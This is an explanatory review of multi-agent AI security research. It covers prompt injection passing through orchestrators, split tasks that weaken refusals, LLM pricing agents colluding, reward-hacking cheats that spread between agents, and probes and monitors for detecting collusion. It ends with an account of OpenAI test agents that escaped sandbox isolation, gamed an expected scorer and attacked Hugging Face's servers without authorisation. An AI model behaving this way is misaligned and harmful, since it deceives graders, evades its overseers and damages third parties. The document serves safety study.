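Harmful text does more damage if it reaches an agent with more permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. The task requires only read permission. One message contains text that requests a payment, and the orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The sub-agent uses a valid credential to call the payment service, which makes the payment.

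The payment service can confirm which agent is calling, but neither it nor the finance sub-agent can detect that the request began in a stranger's email or that the user had authorised only a summary. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem spread across several programs, because the agents pass the request along in ordinary prose and lose the limit on it in the handoff. Yang and colleagues find the same pattern in several attack studies.

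A hijacked agent can do more damage with the help of other agents. A researcher at the security firm AppOmni showed this in Now Assist, the AI platform of the business-software company ServiceNow, by getting a seemingly harmless agent to recruit more powerful ones for a task that nobody had intended. Together they could read, change and delete records, and email the contents of other records to outsiders, despite ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection. According to The Hacker News (2025), AppOmni's Aaron Costello blamed default settings that let agents discover and recruit each other, and said the AI was behaving as configured.

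This looks like an amplified failure. An attacker could have planted instructions in text the first agent read even if that agent had worked alone, but most of the damage required the other agents' permissions. The report describes a researcher's demonstration, with no known victims, and comes from AppOmni, which sells monitoring for such agents.

### Splitting a task

Safety training makes a model likely to refuse requests that look harmful. But when an orchestrator divides such a request into small steps, each step may look harmless.

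Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* with OS-Blind, a set of 300 desktop computer tasks. The user's request is always innocent, and the danger comes from the agent's surroundings or the task's result. In one task, the agent has to deal with a phishing email that has a malicious attachment.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet, working alone, did something harmful in at least one of three runs on 73.0% of the tasks. The rate was 92.7% for CoAct-1, a multi-agent system in which GPT-5 planned the work and Sonnet operated the screen. This comparison changes both the planner and the architecture, but with Sonnet in both roles the rate calculated from the paper's figures is still about 91%, so most of the increase remains. CoAct-1 also had more opportunity to finish something harmful because it could take up to 25 steps on the screen, compared with 15 for Sonnet alone.

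Ding and colleagues tested the cause more directly in a second experiment, using 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused when alone but that CoAct-1 had never refused. They gave Sonnet, again working alone, the orchestrator's full list of steps instead of the user's request. Harmful outcomes rose from 27.9% to 79.1%. (The first figure isn't zero because Sonnet does not refuse consistently.) When they had Sonnet reconstruct the user's request from the steps and used the reconstruction as the instruction, the rate was 86.1%.

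The chosen tasks had already shown the effect, so the size of the increase probably doesn't apply to other tasks. But the experiment does show that dividing the knowledge among several agents can't be the whole explanation, because Sonnet had every step and still went ahead. Rewriting a request as a list of screen operations was enough to remove whatever had prompted the refusal.

The orchestrator also refused more often when it handed over larger subtasks. Of 80 tasks, it refused five when each subtask allowed two actions on the screen, and 15 when a single subtask covered all 20 actions, which still left 65 that it did not refuse. To hand over a whole task, it had to write out a plan, such as logging in to a bank and transferring money, and the plan made the risk easier to recognise.

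### Thirteen designs compared

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when users ask outright for something harmful. The researchers took requests from three existing tests for single agents, which cover using a web browser, writing code and operating a desktop computer, and ran them through 13 designs. The designs differed in the agents' roles, connections, memory and tools, while the requests and scoring rules stayed the same.

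The baseline was a single agent. In three designs, an orchestrator directed one executor, giving it a general goal, a detailed plan, or one action at a time with a check after each. In three more, the orchestrator directed two, three or four specialists, each with only some of the tools. For example, one browser specialist could only click. Two designs removed the orchestrator and arranged four specialists in a fixed chain or in a mesh, where any agent could pass work to any other. The remaining four gave agents more memory, either of their own reasoning or of everything the group had done.

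The researchers recorded how far each request got: an agent refused it during planning, an executor refused it after the handoff, the system took some harmful actions without finishing, or the system completed the harmful task. The table gives the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed in the nine designs without extra memory.

| Design | Browser, 100 tasks | Code, 160 tasks | Desktop, 44 tasks |
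|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and executor, general goal | 5.0% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Orchestrator and executor, detailed plan | 5.0% | 23.1% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and executor, one action at a time | 3.0% | 25.0% | 2.3% |
| Orchestrator and two specialists | 38.0% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and three specialists | 27.0% | 23.8% | 6.8% |
| Orchestrator and four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
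| Chain of four specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh of four specialists | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

In the browser, replacing one agent with an orchestrator and two specialists almost quadrupled the number of harmful tasks completed. Refusals during planning fell from 75% to 40%, and the share of requests that led to at least one harmful action rose from 24% to 58%. Success on ordinary tasks rose slightly, from 92.9% to 95.2%, so a developer who measured only usefulness would have preferred the more dangerous design.

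In the browser tests, stepwise supervision reduced completed harmful tasks to 3%, or three tasks against ten for the single agent. That difference is too small to rely on, and the same arrangement raised the rate in the coding tests from 9.4% to 25%. The browser result also seems to conflict with Ding and colleagues' finding that small steps weaken an orchestrator's refusals. The likely reason is that Hagag and colleagues' orchestrator received an openly harmful request and could refuse it at the start, as it did 82% of the time. In OS-Blind the request is benign, so the orchestrator has to recognise the danger from the plan or the screen.

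Every multi-agent design refused fewer harmful coding requests than the single agent. The chain, whose agents designed, wrote, reviewed and tested the code in that order, refused the fewest, at 42.5%. Hagag and colleagues suggest that a harmful request looked like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents. With two specialists, refusals during planning fell from 84.4% to 14.4%, but the executors refused another 35.6% of requests after the handoff.

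The researchers attribute the low browser rate in the mesh to each agent receiving the whole goal and being able to refuse it. This explanation fits the browser results but is less convincing for code, where the mesh completed more than twice as many harmful tasks as the single agent. The mesh was also worse at ordinary browser tasks, completing 81.0% of them.

Missing context is only part of the problem. Shared information can help an agent recognise harm, but it can also help the group carry it out. Extra memory consistently reduced the rate of completed harmful tasks in only one of six combinations of design and environment, the coding mesh, where it fell from 20.6% to 15.0%. In the desktop mesh, the rate rose from 13.6% to 18.2%.

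### Results for other models

Hagag and colleagues ran the browser tests on five more models. The last column gives each model's highest rate in any design.

| Model | One agent | One action at a time | Two specialists | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 0% | 3% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 2% | 7% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 11% | 40% | 41% |
| Llama 70B | 27% | 31% | 42% | 45% |

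The models that rarely completed harmful tasks alone also rarely completed them in a team. Hagag and colleagues attribute this to stronger safety training. That is plausible, but they did not vary the training. In the coding tests, GPT-5.4 completed no harmful tasks alone and at most 1.2% in any team design.

The desktop tests were less reassuring. GPT-5.4 completed five of the 44 harmful tasks (11.4%) alone and seven (15.9%) with an orchestrator and one executor. GPT-5-mini completed two (4.5%) alone and seven (15.9%) in a chain. All of these models are older than the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 versions that OpenAI tested for prompt injection later in 2026, so the rates for current models may be lower.

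The study tested only attacks by malicious users, not planted instructions, poisoned memory or a hostile agent inside the group. None of its designs included a separate monitor. Language models scored the logs. After one round of corrections, the researchers checked a tenth of the remaining logs and found errors in 7% of those. They corrected these errors, but if the unchecked logs have a similar error rate, scoring errors could account for a gap of a few percentage points between two designs. The jump from 10% to 38% is much too large for such errors to explain.

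### What the evaluations leave out

Hagag and colleagues also tested a single agent on the same tasks, as did Ding and colleagues, so their results can help show the effect of architecture. Most evaluations do not include this comparison. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main contribution is to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. In 21 of them, the researchers studied an attack they could also have tried on one agent, but only six of the 21 made that comparison. The other 15 show that an attack worked in a multi-agent system, but not whether the links between agents made any difference.

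The audit also found 36 works on effects with no meaningful single-agent counterpart, some of which also count in the other group. Twelve of the 36 varied the relation between the agents, for instance by cutting particular communication links. The remaining 24 used some other control or had no clear comparison of this kind.

How to repair a system that leaks data depends on whether the failure was inherited or amplified. Redesigning the connections between agents won't fix an agent that would have leaked the data alone. Hardening each agent separately may not help much when the damage occurred because a limit on authority was lost.

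Results are also difficult to compare across studies. Thirteen of the 44 works calculate an attack success rate, but they count different events. If an attack hijacks one agent out of ten in every run, its success rate is 100% per run but 10% per agent. The two studies of task splitting also count different events. Ding and colleagues count any harmful behaviour in any of three runs, while Hagag and colleagues' main figure counts only completed harmful tasks. If an agent had a 30% chance of doing harm in each run and the runs were independent, Ding and colleagues' method would give a rate of about 66%. The 73.0% that Ding and colleagues report for one agent is therefore not comparable with the 10% that Hagag and colleagues found.

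A single rate can also hide how far an attack spread. An attack that stops at the first agent and one that takes over five agents before a check blocks it both count as failed attacks if the attacker never reaches the final goal. Yang and colleagues want studies to state what they count, such as runs, agents or messages, and to report how far the attack got.

Forty-two of the 44 works kept the same group of agents throughout each run, and the other two let a system start some new agents under a single administrator. None tested what happens when agents from unfamiliar organisations join and leave, which is the situation A2A is designed for.

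## When do agents collude, and how can it be told from coincidence?

Suppose a different AI agent sets the rates at each of two hotels near a conference, and both hotels charge the same high price. The match could have at least four explanations, not all of them collusion. One attacker may control both agents. Each agent may have found that high prices are profitable as long as the other keeps its prices high too. One agent may have seen the other ignore a price cap and done the same. Or both agents may run the same model, read the same demand forecast and arrive at the same price without any contact.

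These explanations predict different results when someone changes one part of the system.

| Explanation | What links the agents | Change that should end the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker directs them | A common source of instructions | Removing the attacker's instructions |
| Incentives reward coordination | Each agent's profit depends on the other's choices | Making coordination unprofitable, for example with fines |
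| Agents copy a peer's rule-breaking | They can see each other's work | Hiding the peer's work |
| They share a model or a source | Nothing passes between them | Giving one of them a different model or source |

The causes can also combine. If an attacker hijacks one agent and makes it cheat, honest agents may copy the cheat.

### One operator behind many agents

*When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network with 100 ordinary users and ten fraudsters, all played by language models. The fraudsters were all told to get as many users as possible to send them money, but they could choose whether to work together. They posted 28 kinds of scam, such as fake investments, jobs and charities, then used private messages to win users' trust and ask for payment.

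To measure the effect of teamwork, the researchers ran the simulation with and without a private channel between the fraudsters. When DeepSeek-R1 played the fraudsters, 17% of users lost money without the channel and 41% with it. The share of private conversations that ended in a payment rose from 35.0% to 60.2%. The fraudsters made scams more visible by commenting on each other's posts. Of the users they contacted privately, 41% heard from at least two fraudsters.

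The simulation was artificial in ways that probably raise these figures. The researchers told the agents to commit fraud, and the victims were also models, with no real money to lose. DeepSeek-V3 fraudsters defrauded 11% of users played by Qwen-2.5-32B, the model used for users in most runs, but only 1% of users played by a stronger model. Adding honest users cut the rate from 12% to 1.4%, as fraudsters fell from one account in 11 to about one in 50. Figures for DeepSeek-V3 against the same kind of victim range from 11% to 18% across the paper, so small differences between figures are weak evidence. The jump from 17% to 41% is larger and is good evidence that communication helped the fraudsters in this setting, but it can't show how many people a real group of agents would defraud.

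Accounts that share an operator also leave a pattern that a platform can look for. A monitoring agent that read public posts and banned suspicious accounts found about three quarters of the DeepSeek-V3 fraudsters without banning any honest user, and the share of users defrauded fell from 15% to 3%. When the ordinary users warned each other instead, that share fell to 2%.

More recently, Angelo (2026) reported in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, published in September, that the company Emergence AI had run eight simulations in which agents using leading models easily teamed up to get around safety restrictions. These simulations can show that agents are capable of this, but they are too few, and depend too much on the situations the company built, to estimate how often agents do it at work. Determining which of the four explanations applies would also require runs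 in which the agents had the same goals but could not contact each other.

### Why high prices can hold without an agreement

Economists have studied the second explanation for decades. As a simple example, suppose two hotels each decide how many rooms to offer per night. The price of a room is 120 minus the total number of rooms they offer, and rooms cost nothing to run.

If each hotel chooses the number of rooms that is best for itself given the other's choice, both offer 40 rooms, the price is 40 and each earns 1,600. This is the competitive outcome, or Nash equilibrium. If they formed a cartel, each would offer 30 rooms at a price of 60 and earn 1,800.

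Either hotel can earn more on a single night by breaking the cartel. If one keeps to 30 rooms, the other can offer 45, which lowers the price to 45 and earns the cheater 2,025. But the hotels compete every night. If the cheated hotel responds by going back to 40 rooms, and both then stay there, the cheater gains 225 once and loses 200 on every later night, compared with keeping to the cartel. Two hotels that expect this response can keep prices high without communicating.

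Researchers often measure the result with a collusion index:

(observed − competitive) / (cartel − competitive)

If each hotel earns 1,700, the index is (1,700 − 1,600) / (1,800 − 1,600) = 0.5, halfway between competition and a cartel.

The index can use profits or prices, and the two can give different results. If each hotel offers 37 rooms, the price is 46 and each earns 1,702. If each offers only 23, the price is 74 and each again earns 1,702. Both cases score about 0.5 on profit, even though guests pay far more in the second. On price, the first scores 0.3 and the second 1.7, because the hotels have raised the price so far above the cartel's that lost bookings reduce their profit.

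### Experiments with pricing agents

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and could write notes for its next turn. The agents could communicate only through their prices. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not tell it how demand worked or that its competitor was a machine, and said nothing about cooperating or retaliating.

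Prices rose above the competitive level anyway. The size of the rise depended on wording that might seem harmless. One version of the instructions repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. Another stated that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level in 21 runs each, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopoly's.

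The effect persisted when the researchers repeated the experiment in February 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and the first version of the instructions. Each firm earned 27.19 on average, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under a monopoly, which gives an index of 0.43. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under a monopoly, which gives an index of 0.71.

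*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found a weaker effect with DeepSeek-V3.1. The first version of the instructions again produced higher prices, but the second produced an average price slightly below the competitive level. Garra then tried three remedies. The index here uses prices, and the figures are for the first version of the instructions, with seven runs in each condition.

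| Condition | Index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the instructions that the market is monitored | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden penalty that grows with overcharging | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller with random prices | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The penalty worked even though the agents saw only their reduced profits and did not know the rule behind them, which supports the incentive explanation. The result of adding a third seller is harder to interpret, because an extra competitor takes customers from both firms whether or not they were coordinating. With one model and seven runs per condition, the exact figures are only a rough guide.

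Agents can also collude by dividing a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), firms run by language models choose how much of several products to make and end up splitting the products between them. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment in *Institutional AI* (2026), using a form of Cournot competition with two firms and two products, and tested ways to stop the collusion. Some specialisation is normal when firms have different costs, so the researchers counted only specialisation above the competitive level. They called a run severe if, for example, a firm's specialisation was more than two and a half times that level.

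Without rules, 50% of 90 runs ended in severe collusion. When the firms' instructions contained a written ban, the share was 44.4%, a difference too small to rely on. Pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents scored worse with the ban than without it. In a third set of runs, a program checked each round's public quantities against published rules. It issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of the round's profit, and as a last resort suspended a firm from the market. Firms that returned to normal competition could earn relief from these penalties. The share of runs ending in severe collusion fell to 5.6%.

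To achieve this improvement, the program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs and impose 427 fines. It also checked for the same signs of specialisation and concentration that determined the final score, so the agents may partly have learned to stay under its thresholds. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms could game fixed thresholds. Still, in both their results and Garra's, changing what agents earn did more than telling them what not to do.

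### What the index cannot show about intent

A high index describes an outcome. Fish and colleagues use "collusion" broadly, to mean prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without being designed to. Collusion in this sense does not require the agents to agree, or even to take each other into account.

The index also depends on knowing the competitive outcome. Suppose an observer who believes rooms cost nothing to run sees the two hotels offer 37 rooms each at a price of 46, and concludes that they are partly colluding. If each room costs about 10 to run, ordinary competition would also lead each hotel to offer 37 rooms. Experimenters avoid this mistake because they write the demand and cost formulas themselves, whereas a regulator has to estimate them.

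Even with the right benchmark, high prices can come from poor exploration, when an agent has never tried a lower price that would earn more. To look for signs of strategy, Fish and colleagues read the agents' written plans. Of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. The researchers then returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and the agent set higher prices. Replacing the plan with one about undercutting lowered prices, though only by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. So the written plans affect prices, and concern about price wars is part of why prices are high.

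Other results fit less well with calculated retaliation. In theory, an agent that cares less about the future has less reason to fear punishment and should cut its price. But when Fish and colleagues told agents that earlier profit was always preferable to later profit, the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. They also found that agents followed their competitor's price changes more closely under the instructions that led to higher prices. Garra found the opposite, so following a rival's prices is not a reliable sign that two agents are keeping prices high.

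Asking the agent whether it will collude is no more reliable. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered that it would not. A merchant could accept that answer in good faith and still end up with an agent that sets prices as a cartel member would.

### When agents copy a peer's cheating

An agent may also break a rule because it has seen another agent do so. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

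Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code aimed at particular test cases. An agent could submit correct code and fail, stop and report the problem, or cheat by making the faulty test pass.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything in the record to copy. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Single agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

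Once a cheat appeared in the record as accepted, almost every agent that saw it cheated too. The table gives the main results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in the first 14 experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated | Share in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| A teammate's cheat, marked accepted | 94% | 4%, with only honest work in the record |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% | 96%, without the note |
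| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and almost always rejected | 34% | None |
| A new problem, after an accepted cheat earlier in the conversation | 70% | 32%, after an empty record |
| A new problem, with only notes from an agent that had seen a cheat | 39% | 32%, after an empty record |
| At least one cheating neighbour in a network of 256 agents | 44% | 2%, with no cheating neighbour |

Vaid considers two explanations for why agents copy cheats from a shared record. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, which would explain why the same cheat spread much more when the record marked it as accepted. The record also shows agents how to cheat, since it contains working code that passes a test no honest solution can pass. That would explain why many agents copied even rejected cheats. The experiments support both explanations. They also suggest that catching a cheat but leaving it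 in the shared record only partly solves the problem, though Vaid didn't test whether deleting the rejected cheat would stop the spread.

Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. When a teammate posted in the team chat that the test was faulty and that the rules forbade working around it, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not marked the cheat as accepted, and 82% cheated if it had. In another experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 with one warning and to 2 with two warnings.

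For the network experiment, Vaid built 12 networks in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Each network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and no submission was labelled. Without warnings, the share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. The comparison of 44% with 2% may overstate the effect of a neighbour, because a problem that tempts one agent to cheat probably tempts its neighbours too. The experiments that changed only the record are better evidence that seeing a cheat causes copying. In the networks, the cheating also didn't carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule.

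Seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases when it could see an accepted cheat. Five of the six models came from OpenAI, so the study can't establish how common either response is. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. In most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

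Copying of this kind differs from a cartel because an agent that copies a cheat gets its passing score whatever its teammates do next, whereas a hotel gains from a high price only if its rival also keeps its price high. Better grading would address the cause of the copying, which fines that depend on joint behaviour would miss. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it has passed tests that the agents can't see.

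### Why agreement can be weak evidence

In the last explanation, the agents don't coordinate at all. The practical danger is that someone treats their agreement as confirmation.

Suppose seven agents check whether a hotel listing is genuine. Each is right 80% of the time, and before the check the listing is as likely to be fake as genuine. If the agents' errors are independent and all seven answer "genuine", the odds that they are right are 4⁷ to 1, or 16,384 to 1. If all seven run the same model on the same text and always make the same mistakes, seven answers are no stronger evidence than one, and the odds are 4 to 1.

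Most groups fall somewhere between these extremes. When n agents make numerical estimates whose errors have a correlation of r, their average is as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent estimates. For seven agents with a correlation of 0.5, this is equivalent to 1.75 independent estimates.

A stricter voting procedure doesn't solve this. The classical guarantee for joint decisions holds only while fewer than a third of the members are faulty, because any two sets of voters large enough to decide must share an honest member. If two of the seven members may be faulty and never answer, the other five must be able to decide. Any two sets of five share at least three members, and at least one of those is honest, so two contradictory decisions can't both pass. If three may be faulty, four votes must be enough to decide. Two sets of four may share only one member, which could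 be faulty and vote both ways. Tolerating three faulty members requires a group of at least ten.

The guarantee depends on how many members are faulty, whatever made them faulty. If all seven agents run the same model and one planted sentence fools it, all seven become faulty at once. The guarantee also covers only whether the honest members reach the same decision, and they can all agree on a false listing that each has read. Yang and colleagues therefore treat both the independence of the evidence and the validity of each vote as part of the security of a group decision.

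Using different models helps to the extent that they make different mistakes, but it does not change their incentives. In the market experiments by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

### Detecting collusion from behaviour

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures collusion by how much it harms a shared goal. Agents work together on tasks such as assigning software jobs or transferring hospital patients, and a formula scores every possible combination of their choices. If the best possible score is 100 and two agents' choices reduce it to 80, the loss, called regret, is 20.

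A loss can also come from a mistake, so the researchers use the same system's performance without collusion as a practical baseline. They also have a language model read the agents' messages for signs of a plan. The two measures often give different results. Some agents' messages contained plans to collude, but their choices did no harm, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". In other cases the choices looked collusive but the messages did not. An auditor who had only the messages or only the choices would misjudge both kinds of case.

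In one study, researchers gave pairs of agents a private channel hidden from the rest of the group to see whether they would collude without being told to. Most of the 19 models tested showed some tendency to collude. Auditors can compare models with this method before using them, but a private conversation is weak evidence of collusion. In one of the study's examples, an agent with no hidden goal used the channel for ordinary teamwork, proposing to divide up poster work to avoid duplication.

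This approach requires the agents' messages, their actions and an agreed formula for the group's goal. A company could have all three for its own agents. Rival hotels have no common goal against which to measure a loss, so an investigator would have to go back to comparing their prices with estimated competitive prices.

### Detecting collusion from inside the models

Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, train a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish colluding agents from honest ones by their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They then combine the probe's scores for all the agents in a group, since an investigator usually doesn't know which members are colluding.

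The training examples are committee discussions in which some agents had instructions to collude. The researchers' benchmark, NARCBench, tests whether the probes also work in other settings. In one of these, agents signalled to each other covertly during a card game. Monitors that read only the transcript and had seen no examples could not tell collusive games from honest ones. The best probe method for each of four open models had an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00 on this game. AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a random collusive run above a random honest one, so guessing would give 0.5. A Claude Sonnet monitor that had seen some of the probes' training examples caught 11 of 20 collusive runs.

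The probes did less well, and worked only partly, when Rose and colleagues tried them in environments built by other researchers, where agents colluded without being asked to. In one of these environments, the agents put their coordination into words in just two of 229 collusive episodes, so reading their messages would have missed nearly all of them. Because the probes don't depend on messages, they would be most useful for this kind of collusion, but this is also where the evidence that they work is weakest.

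A probe with a high AUROC can also be a poor alarm. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) reproduced the perfect score on NARCBench's committee discussions, but on unfamiliar tasks, such as sabotaging a code review, the best method for each model scored between 0.79 and 0.85. If the operator accepts false alarms on 1% of honest runs, these methods catch only 17% to 23% of collusive ones. These detection rates are uncertain because each part of the benchmark has at most 36 honest runs, too few to measure a 1% false-alarm rate.

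The rarer collusion is, the larger the share of alarms that are false. Suppose it occurs in one run in 1,000, and a probe catches 20% of collusive runs but also flags 1% of honest ones. In 100,000 runs, it would catch 20 of the 100 collusive runs and raise 999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 50 would be real.

| | Colosseum | NARCBench probes |
|---|---|---|
| What the investigator needs | Messages, actions and a formula for the group's goal | Internal activations of every agent |
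| Who could use it | The operator of a cooperative system | Someone who runs all the models, or has their developers' help |
| Main result | Most of 19 models showed some tendency to collude through a private channel | 0.99 to 1.00 on the card game, 0.79 to 0.85 on unfamiliar tasks |
| Main weakness | Rivals have no common goal to measure against | Only partial success on collusion without instructions |

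Both methods are easiest to use when one organisation runs all the agents, as OpenAI did in July 2026, when its agents coordinated through channels it had not authorised. The two hotels' agents, by contrast, would probably run on commercial models whose activations neither hotel can see.

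## What happened when isolated OpenAI agents began to cooperate in July 2026?

In July 2026, more than a thousand AI agents that OpenAI was testing separately found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outside attacker directed them. OpenAI's technical report calls this the first known case of a group of agents acting offensively without authorisation.

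Two accounts appeared on 26 August. One is the technical report that OpenAI summarised in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had agreed to let them investigate on its premises.

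### The test and its impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to obtain secret data, called a flag. The instructions prohibited any other route. But the test's creators estimate that in 30 to 40% of the programs, the specified flaw can't lead to the flag. They included these impossible tasks by mistake, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is usable.

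OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full capabilities, so it ran them without many of the safeguards in its customers' versions. It relied instead on isolating each agent in its own virtual computer, called a sandbox, with no internet access. However, the sandboxes all got their software from one internal download service, which did not keep its users' activity separate and so linked agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart.

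### Warnings in May and June

On 12 May, an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed and left a note on the download service asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. An OpenAI team saw some of this activity in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the service as a message board. According to OpenAI, the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

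On 4 July, the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and closed the security holes it knew about. The leaders in charge of the response did not realise how much the agents had been communicating. Testing resumed on 7 July with tens of thousands of agents, some of which could run for days.

### From a request for help to an attack, 8 to 13 July

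On the afternoon of 8 July, some agents again began leaving messages on the service. At about 23:00 UTC, an agent that had not seen those messages started what became the main board. It had concluded that its task was impossible and had noticed traces of other agents' downloads, so it posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but most did not simply submit it. They had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would read their records and fail any agent that had obtained its flag by a forbidden route. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed immediately. Instead, they spent most of the following days trying to get around the check they expected.

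On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July, the same agent made Hugging Face's servers return private data. Hundreds of agents then left other projects to join the attack, and that afternoon one of them began running its own commands on the servers. By 13 July, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of internal data.

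Many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July.

### Disclosure, 16 to 21 July

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the company the next day whether OpenAI's data was affected.

OpenAI's agents were still running, and on 19 July, agents using a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the download service's storage. They used them to regain administrator access to the service. Like the poisoned memory described earlier, this material could influence agents that had never had contact with the agents that left it. Agents also gained control of an OpenAI research cluster that day.

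On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, eight days after agents first took data from Hugging Face, a security alert about activity on OpenAI's own systems prompted the company to act. Its staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face compared the credentials each had found and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

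### How many agents joined

Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board up to 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and about 5% ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

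The 90% figure does not show how a typical agent would respond to an invitation to attack another company. The agents on the board were a small minority of the tens of thousands in the test, and many had already spent hours or days looking for ways to cheat. The impossible tasks explain much of why these agents were on the board. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one the models had solved.

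### How the agents divided the work

On the morning of 9 July, a newly arrived agent found that it had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget of computing time. The founder gave it a file of notes, and the new agent became the board's main organiser. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Many recipients passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this organiser.

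The main organiser did not control the attack on Hugging Face. The founder had prompted the search for credentials, and other agents took over coordination as the attack grew. The main organiser sent some assignments for the attack, but seems to have stopped pursuing it when the recipients found no link between Hugging Face's systems and the test.

The agents also developed rules for working together. An agent could claim a piece of work, ask others to wait, or veto a plan. The rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived. Others ignored requests to pause or overwrote each other's work.

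On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name. Some agents then began signing messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for checking the signatures. These signatures could show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not that the holder had any right to give orders. OpenAI had given no agent on the board that right.

Even so, some agents treated a message from another agent as permission. OpenAI describes a case in which an agent paused because its task did not authorise harm to real systems. Another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent then described this message as authorisation in its reasoning. This resembles the invoice example, in which a finance agent paid because the request came from another agent. On the board, nobody with authority had approved anything at any point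 in the chain.

### Why agents took risks for the group

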